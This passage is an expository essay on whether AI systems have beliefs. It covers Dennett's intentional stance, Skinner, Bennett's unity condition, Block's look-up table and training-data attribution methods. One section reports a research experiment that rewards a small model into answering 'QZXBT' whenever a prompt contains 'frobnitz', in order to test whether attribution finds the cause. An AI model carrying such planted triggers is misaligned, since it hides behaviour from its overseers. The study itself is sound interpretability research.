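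Dennett also doubts that anyone could insert a single belief. He imagines a scientist who can write in the brain's code and writes "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into the brain of Tom, an only child. When a friend asks for the brother's name, Tom may realise that he has no brother and take back the claim, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother. In neither case has the scientist given him the belief, because that would require adding many other beliefs that fit with it.

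These arguments are strong against the view that every belief is a stored sentence, but they do not refute the inner-cause reading. Like Skinner's argument against inner copies of the world, they are compatible with inner states that nothing has to read, such as the weights of a neural network. Dennett allowed that there might be some writing in the brain, especially for passing thoughts, which come one at a time. But someone who thinks beliefs are inner causes still has to say whether people believed that zebras don't wear overcoats before they thought about it. Either they didn't, or a belief can be something that a person's inner states would produce if the question came up.

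### When a pattern is real

According to Dennett, the designer's remark was true because there was a real pattern in the chess program's play, even if nothing inside the program meant "get the queen out early". In *Real Patterns* (1991), he uses six pictures made of dots to explain what he means by "real".

Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the picture shows five black squares. The program that printed the pictures added noise by giving some dots the wrong colour. The noise levels ranged from 1% to 50% (given in a collection edited by Bedau and Humphreys). The squares are invisible in the noisiest picture.

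Listing the colour of every dot in one of these pictures takes 900 bits, one per dot. Describing the squares and then listing the exceptions takes fewer. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is much shorter than the series itself. Dennett adopts this idea and calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if no one ever finds that description.

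Information theory gives the lowest average cost of listing the exceptions. If each dot has a probability q of being the wrong colour, the cost in bits is

900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)].

At 1% noise, this is 900 × (0.0664 + 0.0144), or about 73 bits.

| Noise | Wrong dots, on average | Bits needed for the exceptions | Bits saved out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
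| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

The sender also needs a few bits to describe the squares. At 50% noise, this makes the message slightly longer than the full list, so by Dennett's test the squares are no longer there.

These savings depend on an efficient code. A sender who listed the number of each wrong dot would have to use ten bits per dot, because nine bits can distinguish only 512 dots. At 10% noise, the 90 wrong dots would take 900 bits, which would eliminate the saving even though the squares are still easy to see. It therefore matters that Dennett asks whether a shorter description exists, not whether anyone is using one.

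He then applies the idea to chess using the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer and play chess. An observer could predict it perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realised that the cells were playing chess could look for the best move instead, and could usually predict roughly what would happen next within a few minutes. Predictions based on the short description "it is trying to win" contain some errors, like the wrong dots in the pictures.

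Fodor thought that behaviour shows a pattern of beliefs because there is a cleaner pattern of inner sentences behind it, much as the dot pictures came from a program that first produced perfect squares and then spoiled them. Dennett replied that when selection favours good design, order can also emerge from many small processes, none of which contains it. Birds' wings, for example, conform to the principles of aerodynamics without having those principles written in them. Both kinds of explanation are possible, and behaviour alone can't show which is right for a particular system.

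### Whether belief is only a convenience

Philosophers who treat beliefs as useful fictions are called instrumentalists, and some of Dennett's early writing sounds instrumentalist. In the 1971 essay, Dennett called the choice of the intentional stance "pragmatic" and said it was neither right nor wrong in itself. He also dismissed doubts about whether the chess computer really had beliefs, since he had claimed only that ascribing them worked. In the introduction to *Brainstorms*, he imagined people who talk about "fatigues" as if they were things and wonder whether the same fatigue can go away and come back. A visitor could agree that these people get tired without agreeing that fatigues exist. Dennett thought beliefs, as people ordinarily understand them, were no better suited to a scientific theory than fatigues.

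By 1981 Dennett was more careful, calling belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one that people can discern only from the intentional stance. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but they don't decide whether it works.

The philosopher Robert Nozick had challenged this by imagining Martians so clever that they can predict every human movement from physics alone. They would no more need the intentional stance for people than an engineer needs it for a thermostat, which might suggest that people are believers only to less intelligent observers. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss what different movements have in common. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. All of these would be orders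 for 500 shares, and the Martians can't see that if they look only at particles.

The dot pictures support Dennett on this point. At 25% noise, there is a description more than a hundred bits shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone finds it convenient. So calling his view "predictive convenience" is unfair if that means an ascription is true because it suits the observer.

The label fits better when observers have to choose between patterns. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the colour of the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder. Both get rich, and Dennett says there may be no grounds for calling one right and the other wrong.

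Dennett says much the same about some beliefs. In *Brainstorms*, an art critic called Sam praises his son's mediocre paintings for the rest of his life. Perhaps love has blinded him to their faults, or perhaps he sees the faults and hides his opinion out of loyalty. If both explanations fit everything Sam ever says and does, Dennett doubts that Sam must have had one belief rather than the other. Someone who holds the inner-cause reading can reply that Sam's brain may well contain the answer. Both sides can agree that beliefs are objective, but they disagree about whether anything beyond the pattern in Sam's behaviour could settle which belief he had.

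The comparison with dots also has a weakness. A short description of a dot picture lets the friend rebuild it exactly, but "he ordered 500 shares" leaves out the finger movements. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work complicates Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed descriptions of fine detail. Dennett allows descriptions that keep only the pattern that matters to us, but somebody then has to decide which details don't matter. The observer's interests therefore have more influence on which beliefs we attribute than on how we describe the squares.

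### The thermostat

A thermostat turns on the boiler when a room gets cold. We can predict this by saying that it wants the room to be warmer and believes that the boiler will help. Dennett was willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and a few desires, though many people think an account of belief has failed if it counts thermostats as believers. He regarded the thermostat as the most rudimentary case worth considering, and argued that it differs from a person in degree.

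Dennett points out that a thermostat's states are barely about temperature, because the same device, attached to other equipment, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition gives its inner states more functions and makes the device harder to use for anything except heating rooms, until its states have only one sensible interpretation. The additions also require a much more complicated inner structure, so Dennett concludes that his "apparently shallow and instrumentalistic criterion" severely limits what a genuine believer can be like inside.

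Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who agreed with much of Dennett's work, thought a plain thermostat should not count as having beliefs or wants at all. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he points out that one mechanism explains everything it does. The switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70, so there is no need to add that the thermostat wants the room to be at 68. Bennett holds that when a single mechanism covers all the behaviour that a mental explanation covers, the mental explanation is false.

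An animal looking for food, by contrast, may run, dig, swim or keep still, in response to a smell, a sound or something it sees. A single mechanism is unlikely to explain all of these episodes and nothing else, but in each of them the animal does what it thinks will get it food. Bennett calls this requirement the unity condition, and says that a system can meet it to a greater or lesser degree.

Bennett tests the condition on a chameleon catching a fly with its tongue. The chameleon seems to want the fly, but if biologists found one simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement, he expects that thoughtful people would say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that having only one way of catching flies should not disqualify a creature from having beliefs. Bennett replied that a creature with one movement could still qualify if many different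 kinds of clue led to that movement. If one kind of stimulus always triggers it, he saw little reason to say that the creature is thinking.

The dot pictures suggest a similar verdict on the thermostat. "It wants the room to be at 68 degrees" is hardly shorter than saying when the switch opens and closes, and it is less exact. Dennett could therefore have excluded the thermostat by his own test. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), Bennett urged Dennett to adopt the unity condition and quoted him as already accepting that a very simple mechanical explanation can disconfirm a mental one. Bennett also advised him to stop talking about "stances", because the word made him sound like less of a realist than he was.

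The unity condition works well for the model that read a notice about a closed bridge. If the model recommends the motorway whenever the words "bridge closed" appear, a link between that phrase and that reply explains its behaviour without mentioning a belief. That link is not enough if the model also responds to a driver's complaint about a barrier and allows for the closure in other languages and other tasks, because the messages then have no wording in common, and neither do the replies. Researchers can measure this kind of coherence in a model's answers statistically.

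A language model computes the next token whether it is writing poems, recipes or answers about the bridge, so a sceptic who points to that single mechanism has not explained what the answers about the bridge have in common. Bennett makes the same point about the chemistry of an animal's body, which is at work whether or not the animal is looking for food.

### Success as evidence of agency

The philosopher Christian List accepts that the intentional stance is a good test for agency but denies that passing the test is what makes something an agent. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, compares the test to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move. List argues similarly that if people can explain an AI system well only by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals,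 that is evidence that it really is one.

Some would reply that talk of agents is merely a useful shortcut, because the system's algorithms produce all of its behavior. List answers that one could say the same of people and their neurons. Political scientists still explain votes by what voters want, and that explanation is not wrong just because the votes can also be described in terms of neurons.

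Under Dennett's formula, the alien tax lawyer Rudolfo is a believer whatever anyone later finds inside his head. In List's version, successful prediction is only evidence of belief, so a later discovery could outweigh it, just as a driving test could show that someone with a licence can't drive.

The strength of the evidence depends on why people need to attribute beliefs and wants to the program. They may need to only because the program is too complicated for them to follow, as Dennett said of the chess computers of 1971, and in that case the need reflects their own limits. The evidence is stronger if the attribution explains something that even a complete account of the program's steps would leave out, such as why many different sequences of steps all end with the capture of the queen.

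Evidence that a system is an agent is not by itself evidence for each belief people ascribe to it. The rival chess program may well have been an agent that wanted to win, but it could have been one without having any belief about when to bring out its queen.

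## Two chess programs that learn overnight and Dennett's case against Skinner

By the 1970s Skinner was arguing that a science of behaviour leaves no room for free and responsible people. In *Skinner Skinned* (1978), a chapter of *Brainstorms*, Dennett replied that this conclusion rests on a mistake about explanation. Sceptics may be making the same mistake when they say that a chatbot has no beliefs because it only predicts the next word.

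### Why beliefs can't be the last word

Dennett found most of Skinner's objections to mental words weak or inconsistent, but he thought Skinner came close to an important truth in objecting to explanations that need a viewer inside the head. Skinner's argument against inner copies of the world also concerned such explanations. Skinner had described a television cartoon in which a little man sees flashes on a screen in the brain and pulls a lever to withdraw a pricked finger, but explaining how the little man responds would take another cartoon.

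Dennett argued that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires leaves a similar gap. Tom's beliefs and desires explain why he is on the uptown bus only if he is rational enough to combine them, so they can't also explain why he is rational. Suppose someone asks the designer of a chess computer how the computer worked out that it should move its knight, and the designer replies that it recognised that its opponent couldn't counterattack without losing a rook. This explains the point of the move, but not how a machine can recognise anything. Psychology has to explain intelligence, so its explanations can't end with words like "recognise" that take intelligence for granted.

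Skinner concluded that psychologists should do without such words. Dennett thought they could use them provisionally, as early geneticists used the word "gene". Those geneticists knew that something passed traits from parents to offspring, and they made progress for years without knowing what it was. Similarly, a psychologist can describe what a store of beliefs would have to do and leave the mechanism to later research.

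Language models are unusual because their developers can list every calculation a model performs without knowing which, if any, function as beliefs.

### Explaining and explaining away

A complete account of the mechanism would not necessarily show that the beliefs were an illusion. Physicists can use the properties of colourless atoms to explain why an American flag is red, white and blue, and their explanation doesn't show that the flag is colourless. Other explanations do explain something away, as when a sceptic catches a clairvoyant cheating.

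Dennett's example of explaining away is the apparent thoughtfulness of the *Sphex* wasp. Before laying her eggs, the wasp digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to the entrance. She leaves it there while she inspects the burrow, then comes out and pulls it in. But if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times in a row without ever pulling the cricket straight in.

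Skinner's explanation of the pigeon's turning similarly undermined his students' talk of hopes and expectations. Dennett thought Skinner had wrongly concluded that every explanation of behaviour would show its subject to be less intelligent than it seemed. We give up our first impression of the wasp because the explanation is so simple. If Skinner had given the students hundreds of pages about complex mechanisms inside the pigeon, they would probably have decided it was quite clever after all.

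Simplicity can't be the whole test, because the chess-playing patterns in the Game of Life also follow one simple rule. Explaining the wasp's behavior as a fixed routine also predicts her mistakes better than explaining it by what she wants. If the routine restarts whenever the cricket has moved, we would expect her to inspect the burrow repeatedly, whereas if she wanted to check that the burrow was safe, one inspection should be enough.

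### A first hold-up

Dennett doubted that Skinner could explain most human behaviour so simply. He took up one of Skinner's own examples, in which a robber demands a man's wallet. The man has never been robbed before, but he sensibly hands it over. Nobody has reinforced him for doing this, so Skinner has to say that handing over the wallet belongs to some more general type of behaviour that others have reinforced.

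That type is hard to specify. The man would probably also empty his pockets for a woman with a bomb, though he has had no training in that either. Apologising may usually have worked when people threatened him in the past, but he doesn't apologise to the robber. Dennett's explanation is that the man has learned to do what he believes a person wants when he believes that person is threatening him and he wants to avoid harm. This covers both the robber and the bomber, but it uses "want" and "believe", the words Skinner wanted to avoid.

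Dennett also said that Skinner would have been proved right if people gave up their wallets only after training, and still did so when the robber showed that his gun was empty or stood between two policemen. In that case, people would be little better than the wasp.

### A contest with no record

Dennett next imagines a contest to predict a chess computer's moves. Skinner records every move the computer makes and what follows. He predicts that it will move its queen to a certain square because similar moves in similar positions have paid off. This method might never work unless he knows how the computer was first set up, but Dennett allows that years of records might make him a good predictor. Skinner's rival takes the intentional stance and looks for the best move.

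The contest becomes harder for Skinner when the programs can learn. Each one scores positions with a weighted formula and adjusts the weights according to how well they have worked. Two such programs play each other all night while nobody records the games, and by morning both have improved greatly. In principle, someone could work out how they had changed from the starting programs and the number of games, or by taking them apart, but Dennett rejects both methods as impractical.

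The rival can still predict the programs' moves about as well as a stranger's at a chess club, but Skinner no longer has the history his method needs. He can look for the best move, predict that the program will make it, and then infer that similar moves must have been rewarded overnight. But his prediction came from treating the program as a good player, and he added the history afterwards to suit his theory.

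Dennett compares this to a joke in Molière, in which a doctor says opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to make people sleep. Skinner had accused mental explanations of being equally empty. Dennett replies that Skinner's imagined histories have the same fault, because Skinner can say only that they had the effect he needs to explain. They differ only in placing the empty power outside the organism.

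Skinner argued in 1974 that even when people don't know someone's history, guessing about it is more useful than guessing about the feelings it produced. Dennett agreed that feelings are a poor basis for prediction, but thought beliefs and intentions were a much better one.

He also asked what all the possible histories have in common. Suppose one program starts with a weight of 1.0 for rooks on open files. It adds 0.1 after each win in which it used such a rook, and subtracts 0.1 after each such loss. Three wins and one loss would leave the weight at 1.2, and so would thirty wins and twenty-eight losses. On Dennett's view, these histories are alike because each taught the program the same thing, roughly that rooks belong on open files. Someone who agrees with Skinner could reply that they are alike because each left the weight at 1.2. That is a good answer for such a simple program, but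 it explains the next move by the program's current internal state, so it does not support the training-history reading.

### Chomsky's dilemma

Chomsky had made a related criticism in his 1959 review of *Verbal Behavior*, which the journal *Language* reprinted in 2024. The terms "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have fairly clear meanings in Skinner's experiments. Chomsky argued that with those meanings the terms cover almost nothing that people say, and that if Skinner uses them loosely, they are just new names for ordinary mental ideas.

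For example, suppose a man looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would say that subtle properties of the painting controlled this response. But the man could also have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or reminded him of a camping trip. Skinner would name a different property as the stimulus for each remark, and could do so only after hearing it. Chomsky concluded that such stimuli have been "driven back into the organism" and are no longer part of the outside world.

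Chomsky thought "reinforcement" had also lost its meaning. Skinner wrote that artists are reinforced by the effect of their work on other people, even though the artists may never learn of it. "Reinforced by" then seems to mean little more than "wants" or "likes". Chomsky also objected to defining belief as a tendency to act, because someone can firmly believe that many of Sophocles' plays are lost without being inclined to do anything about it.

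The criticism of "reinforcement" is weaker when applied to language models, because in reinforcement learning the reward is a number that developers can record. The painting example still applies, since a prompt also has endless properties that might explain a reply, but researchers can change one property at a time and see whether the reply changes.

### Place's defence and Foxall's compromise

The British philosopher U. T. Place defended Skinner against Dennett, and Dennett replied. According to Place, they largely agreed about what was wrong with Skinner's reasons for rejecting mental explanations. They disagreed about what makes an explanation mental, and about whether science ever has to reject such explanations. Place thought Skinner's analysis of behaviour could be kept without Skinner's arguments for it, whereas Dennett's view ruled out the analysis too.

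The overnight contest gives Place some support. Both programs improved because of the consequences of their moves, as Skinner would have said. Dennett shows that Skinner can't use the history of those consequences without a record of it, but he doesn't show that the history had no effect.

In *Intentional Behaviorism Revisited*, Foxall (2008) tried to combine the two approaches. He accepted that behaviourists can predict and influence behaviour, often outside the laboratory as well as inside. But he thought they couldn't explain what an action means to the person doing it, why behaviour continues across times and places, or which of many possible learning histories produced it. He found it unscientific to assume that a suitable learning history must exist. He proposed that behaviourists continue their experiments but use beliefs and desires to fill these gaps.

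Foxall's example of Oedipus suggests that we would need to attribute beliefs even if no records were missing. Oedipus intentionally married Jocasta, who was his mother, but he did not intentionally marry his mother. These were the same event, so we can't distinguish what he meant to do from what he did unwittingly just by describing the wedding. We also have to mention what he believed.

### When the record exists

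A language model's developers are better placed than Skinner was on the morning after the chess games, because they can keep the training text and log every reward. Outsiders can rarely check this record, since companies usually keep their training data private. The record is also far too long to read, so researchers use training-data attribution, which *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines as estimating how a model's output would change if someone removed a training example or changed its weight.

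The direct method is to remove the example, train the model again and compare the results, but doing this for every document would require too much computation to be feasible. A common alternative, the influence function, estimates the effect without retraining.

A model with one number, θ, shows how this works. It predicts that every measurement will equal θ, and its loss on a measurement z is ½(θ − z)². Training on 100 measurements sets θ to their average, which is 5. One of the measurements was 9, and we want to know how much it helped the model predict a new value of 7. Without the 9, the average would be about 4.96, and the loss on the new value would rise from 2 to about 2.08.

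The influence function uses the slope of each loss, meaning how fast it changes as θ changes. The slope is 5 − 7 = −2 for the new value and 5 − 9 = −4 for the old measurement. The curvature of the average loss, which is how fast its slope changes, is 1. The estimated rise in loss is therefore

(slope for new value × slope for old measurement) / (curvature × number of measurements) = (−2 × −4) / (1 × 100) = 0.08.

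This matches the result of retraining. A language model has a separate slope for every weight, and its curvature is a table too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it. The theory also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, which rarely happens.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether such estimates find the right text. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or that mentioned both names in a fact, such as Paris and France. For rarer names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two. They kept the questions that only the model trained on all the text got right, and checked how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential had the pattern or both names.

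| What the model had learned | Relevant sentences in the top ten, best method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in certain questions | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore", which need a negative | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a mixed collection of public texts | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

Many of the other sentences about grammar were indirectly relevant. The results for facts are harder to interpret. In one test on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Perhaps the method missed the important sentences, or perhaps the model learned partly from sentences that didn't mention both names. If it did, the history behind "the model believes Paris is the capital of France" includes many sentences that don't state that fact.

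Removing the supporting sentences also had a surprisingly small effect. The Wikipedia model had learned 20.5% of the facts that its training text supported well, and filtering lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. The filters may have missed some sentences, and the second model could gain some facts on the multiple-choice test while losing others. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* identifies repetition as another difficulty for attribution. If a thousand documents state a fact, removing any one of them changes very little, although together they may be the reason the model learned it.

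These methods usually explain a single answer, but "the model wants approval" describes a trait. *Concept Influence* (2026) therefore looks for training examples that affect a concept or trait. Sindlinger and colleagues report that this finds the relevant examples more directly than the standard method, which tends to find text on the same general subject as the question.

Even with a complete record, people could choose the account of the history that suits their theory. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim and ignore contrary results from other methods.

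### Finding the reward that taught a habit

Attribution is less developed for reinforcement learning, where *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes a "critical gap". In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution by teaching a small model to answer "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz". The model first learned this from ten written examples. Early in reinforcement learning, Nautiyal then gave a bonus reward to some of the replies that contained "QZXBT".

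The bonuses almost certainly strengthened the habit. In three earlier runs with a very similar design, retraining without the rewarded replies made the habit less common by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other replies made no difference.

The attribution methods mostly found when the model was learning, not what had taught it the habit. They found the relevant stages of training more than four times as often as chance, but a ranking that ignored the habit and used only the size of the change each stage called for did about as well. When Nautiyal looked at individual replies, the results varied between training runs, and even between fresh sets of replies from the same model. Analysing only the part of the reply that contained the nonsense word gave a more promising result.

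Nautiyal had deliberately given the habit a concentrated cause. He cites work by Blank and colleagues suggesting that sycophancy is spread throughout the data on people's preferences, so that filtering it out would discard much of that data.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) identifies a further problem, which also arises for Dennett's chess programs. To find out what one game contributed, we could delete it and either keep all the later games as they were or let the programs play on, perhaps in different games. These two methods give the same result for a model that learns from a fixed text, but they can give different results for a chess program that learns from its own games or a language model that learns from its own replies.

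The record makes the training-history reading much easier to test than it was for Skinner. A claim that a certain reward produced a habit can now be shown to be false. But someone who knew every document and reward would still have to work out how the model will respond to a situation it has never met. The man with the wallet was also in a situation he had never met.

### "It only predicts the next word"

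Dennett's distinction also applies to the most common attempt to explain away a language model's beliefs. In "Skinner Skinned" he mocked the claim that computers can't really think because they can only add, subtract, multiply and divide. By the same reasoning, a computer can't really multiply, because it only adds very fast, and it can't really add, because it only opens and closes switches. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) makes a similar argument. If we call a model only a next-word predictor, we might as well say it doesn't predict words either and only crunches numbers.

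The redescription fallacy is an example of what Cappelen and Dever call the "Just an X" fallacy in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Hussain, Mata and Wulff complain in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that sceptics who say "just" often don't say which capacity the models lack. Some readers had taken Murray Shanahan's earlier work to support this kind of scepticism, but he rejected that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) and regretted some of his wording.

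The slogan is partly true. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that the models predict tokens but points out that a model with tools can also choose actions by predicting tokens.

A more careful sceptic might say that next-word prediction explains everything a chatbot does. Cappelen and Dever ask whether "everything" includes understanding questions. If it does, the sceptic has admitted that the chatbot understands them, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. But the sceptic could avoid this dilemma by offering to explain only the words on the screen. Similarly, we can describe the wasp's movements without deciding whether she is checking her burrow, and then ask which explanation predicts them best.

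Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) show in *Deflating Deflationism* that the sceptic's explanation does badly on that test. They argue that a debunking explanation has to be both incompatible with the mental explanation and better than it.

Describing a language model as a next-word predictor often doesn't rule out other explanations of its behaviour. To predict what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model might use logic, or it might have memorised the sentence. We can't tell which just from knowing that it predicts words.

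Next-word prediction isn't clearly the better explanation either. In one common test, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A model that understands other people's beliefs should say that Sally will look in the basket, and should also succeed when the story changes. A model that matches superficial patterns should often fail on the new version. Both models predict the next word, so we can't tell which result to expect just from knowing that a model does this.

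Superficial pattern matching is a more useful hypothesis because it predicts particular mistakes. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on his son, saying, "that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, models gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died or that the surgeon was male. Like the wasp's repeated inspections, this mistake suggests a fixed link between a familiar situation and a familiar response.

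But people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although they know the story is about Noah. So the model's mistake on the surgeon riddle gives us reason to doubt that it was reasoning about that surgeon, but no reason to doubt that it ever reasons.

Debunking works better against reports of conscious experience. As with "I hope", a model could learn to write "I am in pain" from people's descriptions of pain, whether or not it felt anything.

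Some sceptics argue that the wrong kind of training rules out understanding. Emily Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a model's text can't reflect any idea of what the reader is thinking, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent people's minds in order to predict what they write, or to earn rewards based on what they prefer.

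Refuting these arguments doesn't prove that chatbots have beliefs. Cappelen and Dever think they do. In a passage quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), they call ChatGPT a full linguistic and cognitive agent "on par with humans". Grzankowski and colleagues are more modest. They would ascribe belief in a limited sense to any model that meets the conditions of the inner-cause reading, even if it lacks the feelings and self-awareness that accompany many human beliefs.

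## A look-up table, a small network and whether inner structure matters

Saying that a chatbot only predicts words doesn't rule out that it has beliefs, but good answers may not be enough to show that it does. On the inner-cause reading, whose best-known defender was Jerry Fodor, what produces the answers also matters.

### Fodor's three conditions

In a 1987 passage that *AI Wellbeing* quotes, Fodor proposed that a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if it posits states that meet three conditions. The states must have content, so that a belief can be true or false. They must also have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them.

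*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) gives an example of such a generalisation. People who believe that a train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and learn that there is snow, typically come to believe that the train will be late. A smoke alarm has a state that carries information about smoke and causes a noise, but it draws no conclusions from that state, so it fails the third condition.

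None of the conditions requires beliefs to be sentences in an inner code, as Fodor thought they were, so a neural network might meet them in some other way.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine to show that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. His target was a refined version of the Turing test. In the original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The refined version drops the judge, who may be gullible, and counts a system as intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

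Block's machine has this capacity for an hour at a time. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one side makes sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the person's next message, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far.

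Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant.

Block thinks the machine's origin doesn't matter. If the same recordings had come together by a cosmic accident, the machine would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple. He also doesn't require a thinker to work as people do, and he accepts that Martians who behaved like us but processed information very differently could still be intelligent.

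This machine has no single state that represents the bridge as closed and helps to produce all its answers about the bridge. When someone pastes in the notice about the closed bridge and asks for a route, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with exactly those words and outputs the next line, which recommends the motorway. Its answer about the ambulance comes from a different entry, and its answer in German from another. An engineer could therefore change one entry to send drivers over the bridge without changing the other answers, whereas a person who came to think the bridge was open would change all of their answers.

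Attributing the belief still predicts the machine's answers, so on the predictive reading the machine seems to be a believer. Dennett, who responded to an earlier version of the paper at a conference in 1978, wanted to exclude it by requiring an intelligent system to reply sensibly without a combinatorial explosion, in which each further sentence multiplies the number of entries. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. Block is right, but the concession is small, because Dennett's condition rules out a giant table without requiring any inner state that means "the bridge is closed".

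### How large the table would be

Suppose a conversation has 100 positions and any of 50,000 words can fill each one. The number of possible conversations is

50,000^100 = 10^(100 × log₁₀ 50,000) ≈ 10^(100 × 4.7) = 10^470.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, does the same calculation with 10,000 words and gets 10^400, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Language models have billions or trillions of parameters, mostly weights (Yetman, 2025, *Representation in large language models*). A trillion is only 10^12, so a model could not hold the table even if each weight stored a whole conversation.

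But most of these sequences are gibberish, and the programmers list only sensible conversations. Block guesses, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10^15 twenty-word sentences make sense. A hundred words would then be five such sentences, giving 10^75 combinations. He also suggests restricting the test to Basic English, a simplified vocabulary of 850 words.

| What the table covers, for 100 words | Entries |
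|---|---|
| Every sequence from 50,000 words | 10^470 |
| Every sequence from 10,000 words | 10^400 |
| Every sequence from 850 words | 10^293 |
| Only sequences of meaningful sentences, on Block's guess | 10^75 |

Even the smallest of these tables has 10^63 times as many entries as a trillion-parameter model has weights, and a hundred words is a short conversation. Block estimates 10^1500 entries for an hour's conversation of a hundred sentences.

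Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, argued that it is physically impossible for a memorising machine to pass the Turing test. He calculated how much information space and time can hold and transmit. He explains in a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that such a machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds.

Block had already replied that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because he was attacking a view about what intelligence is, and a single imaginable exception can refute a definition. This is a good reply, and it also counts against Dennett's formula if the formula is meant to define belief for every possible system. But it gives no reason to think that an actual chatbot works like his machine. The size of the table suggests that it doesn't, because any system small enough to build that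 can hold a long and varied conversation must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

Choi makes a similar point with arithmetic. No finite table can list the product of every pair of numbers, but a short set of rules for multiplication covers every case. He therefore says that a system memorises if its description has to grow with the number of its answers, and knows if a description of fixed length can produce more and more answers.

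### Whether real networks look things up

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) remarks that GPT-4 can seem like "a thought experiment come to life". Researchers can test a real network on questions that were not in its training data to check whether it is retrieving its answers.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small model that changed its method while learning modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first it memorised the answers to its training problems, so it got all of those right but did badly on new ones. After much more training it did well on new problems too, and Nanda and colleagues, who studied the model, found that it was now placing the numbers on a circle and adding them there. Tests on the training problems alone would have shown no difference, although the process inside had changed.

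Another experiment used the board game Othello, which has four possible opening moves. Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves, leaving out the quarter of possible games that begin with one of those openings. Yetman reports that when they tested it on the full range of games, 99.98% of its moves were legal, compared with 99.99% for a model trained without the gap. If a quarter of the test moves came from the missing games, then at most 0.08% of those moves were illegal, even if all the mistakes happened there. A table copied from the training games would have had no entries for the missing games.

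Some sceptics suggest a looser kind of table, which matches each input to similar ones. Yetman imagines an English–French translator that has never seen the word "kitty" but translates it as *chaton*, the French for "kitten", because the two English words share several pairs of letters. He replies that this system already represents features of its input. He may be right, but representing letter pairs is very different from having a belief about cats, so showing that a model is not an exact look-up table does not establish what it represents.

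### A small network with sixteen sentences

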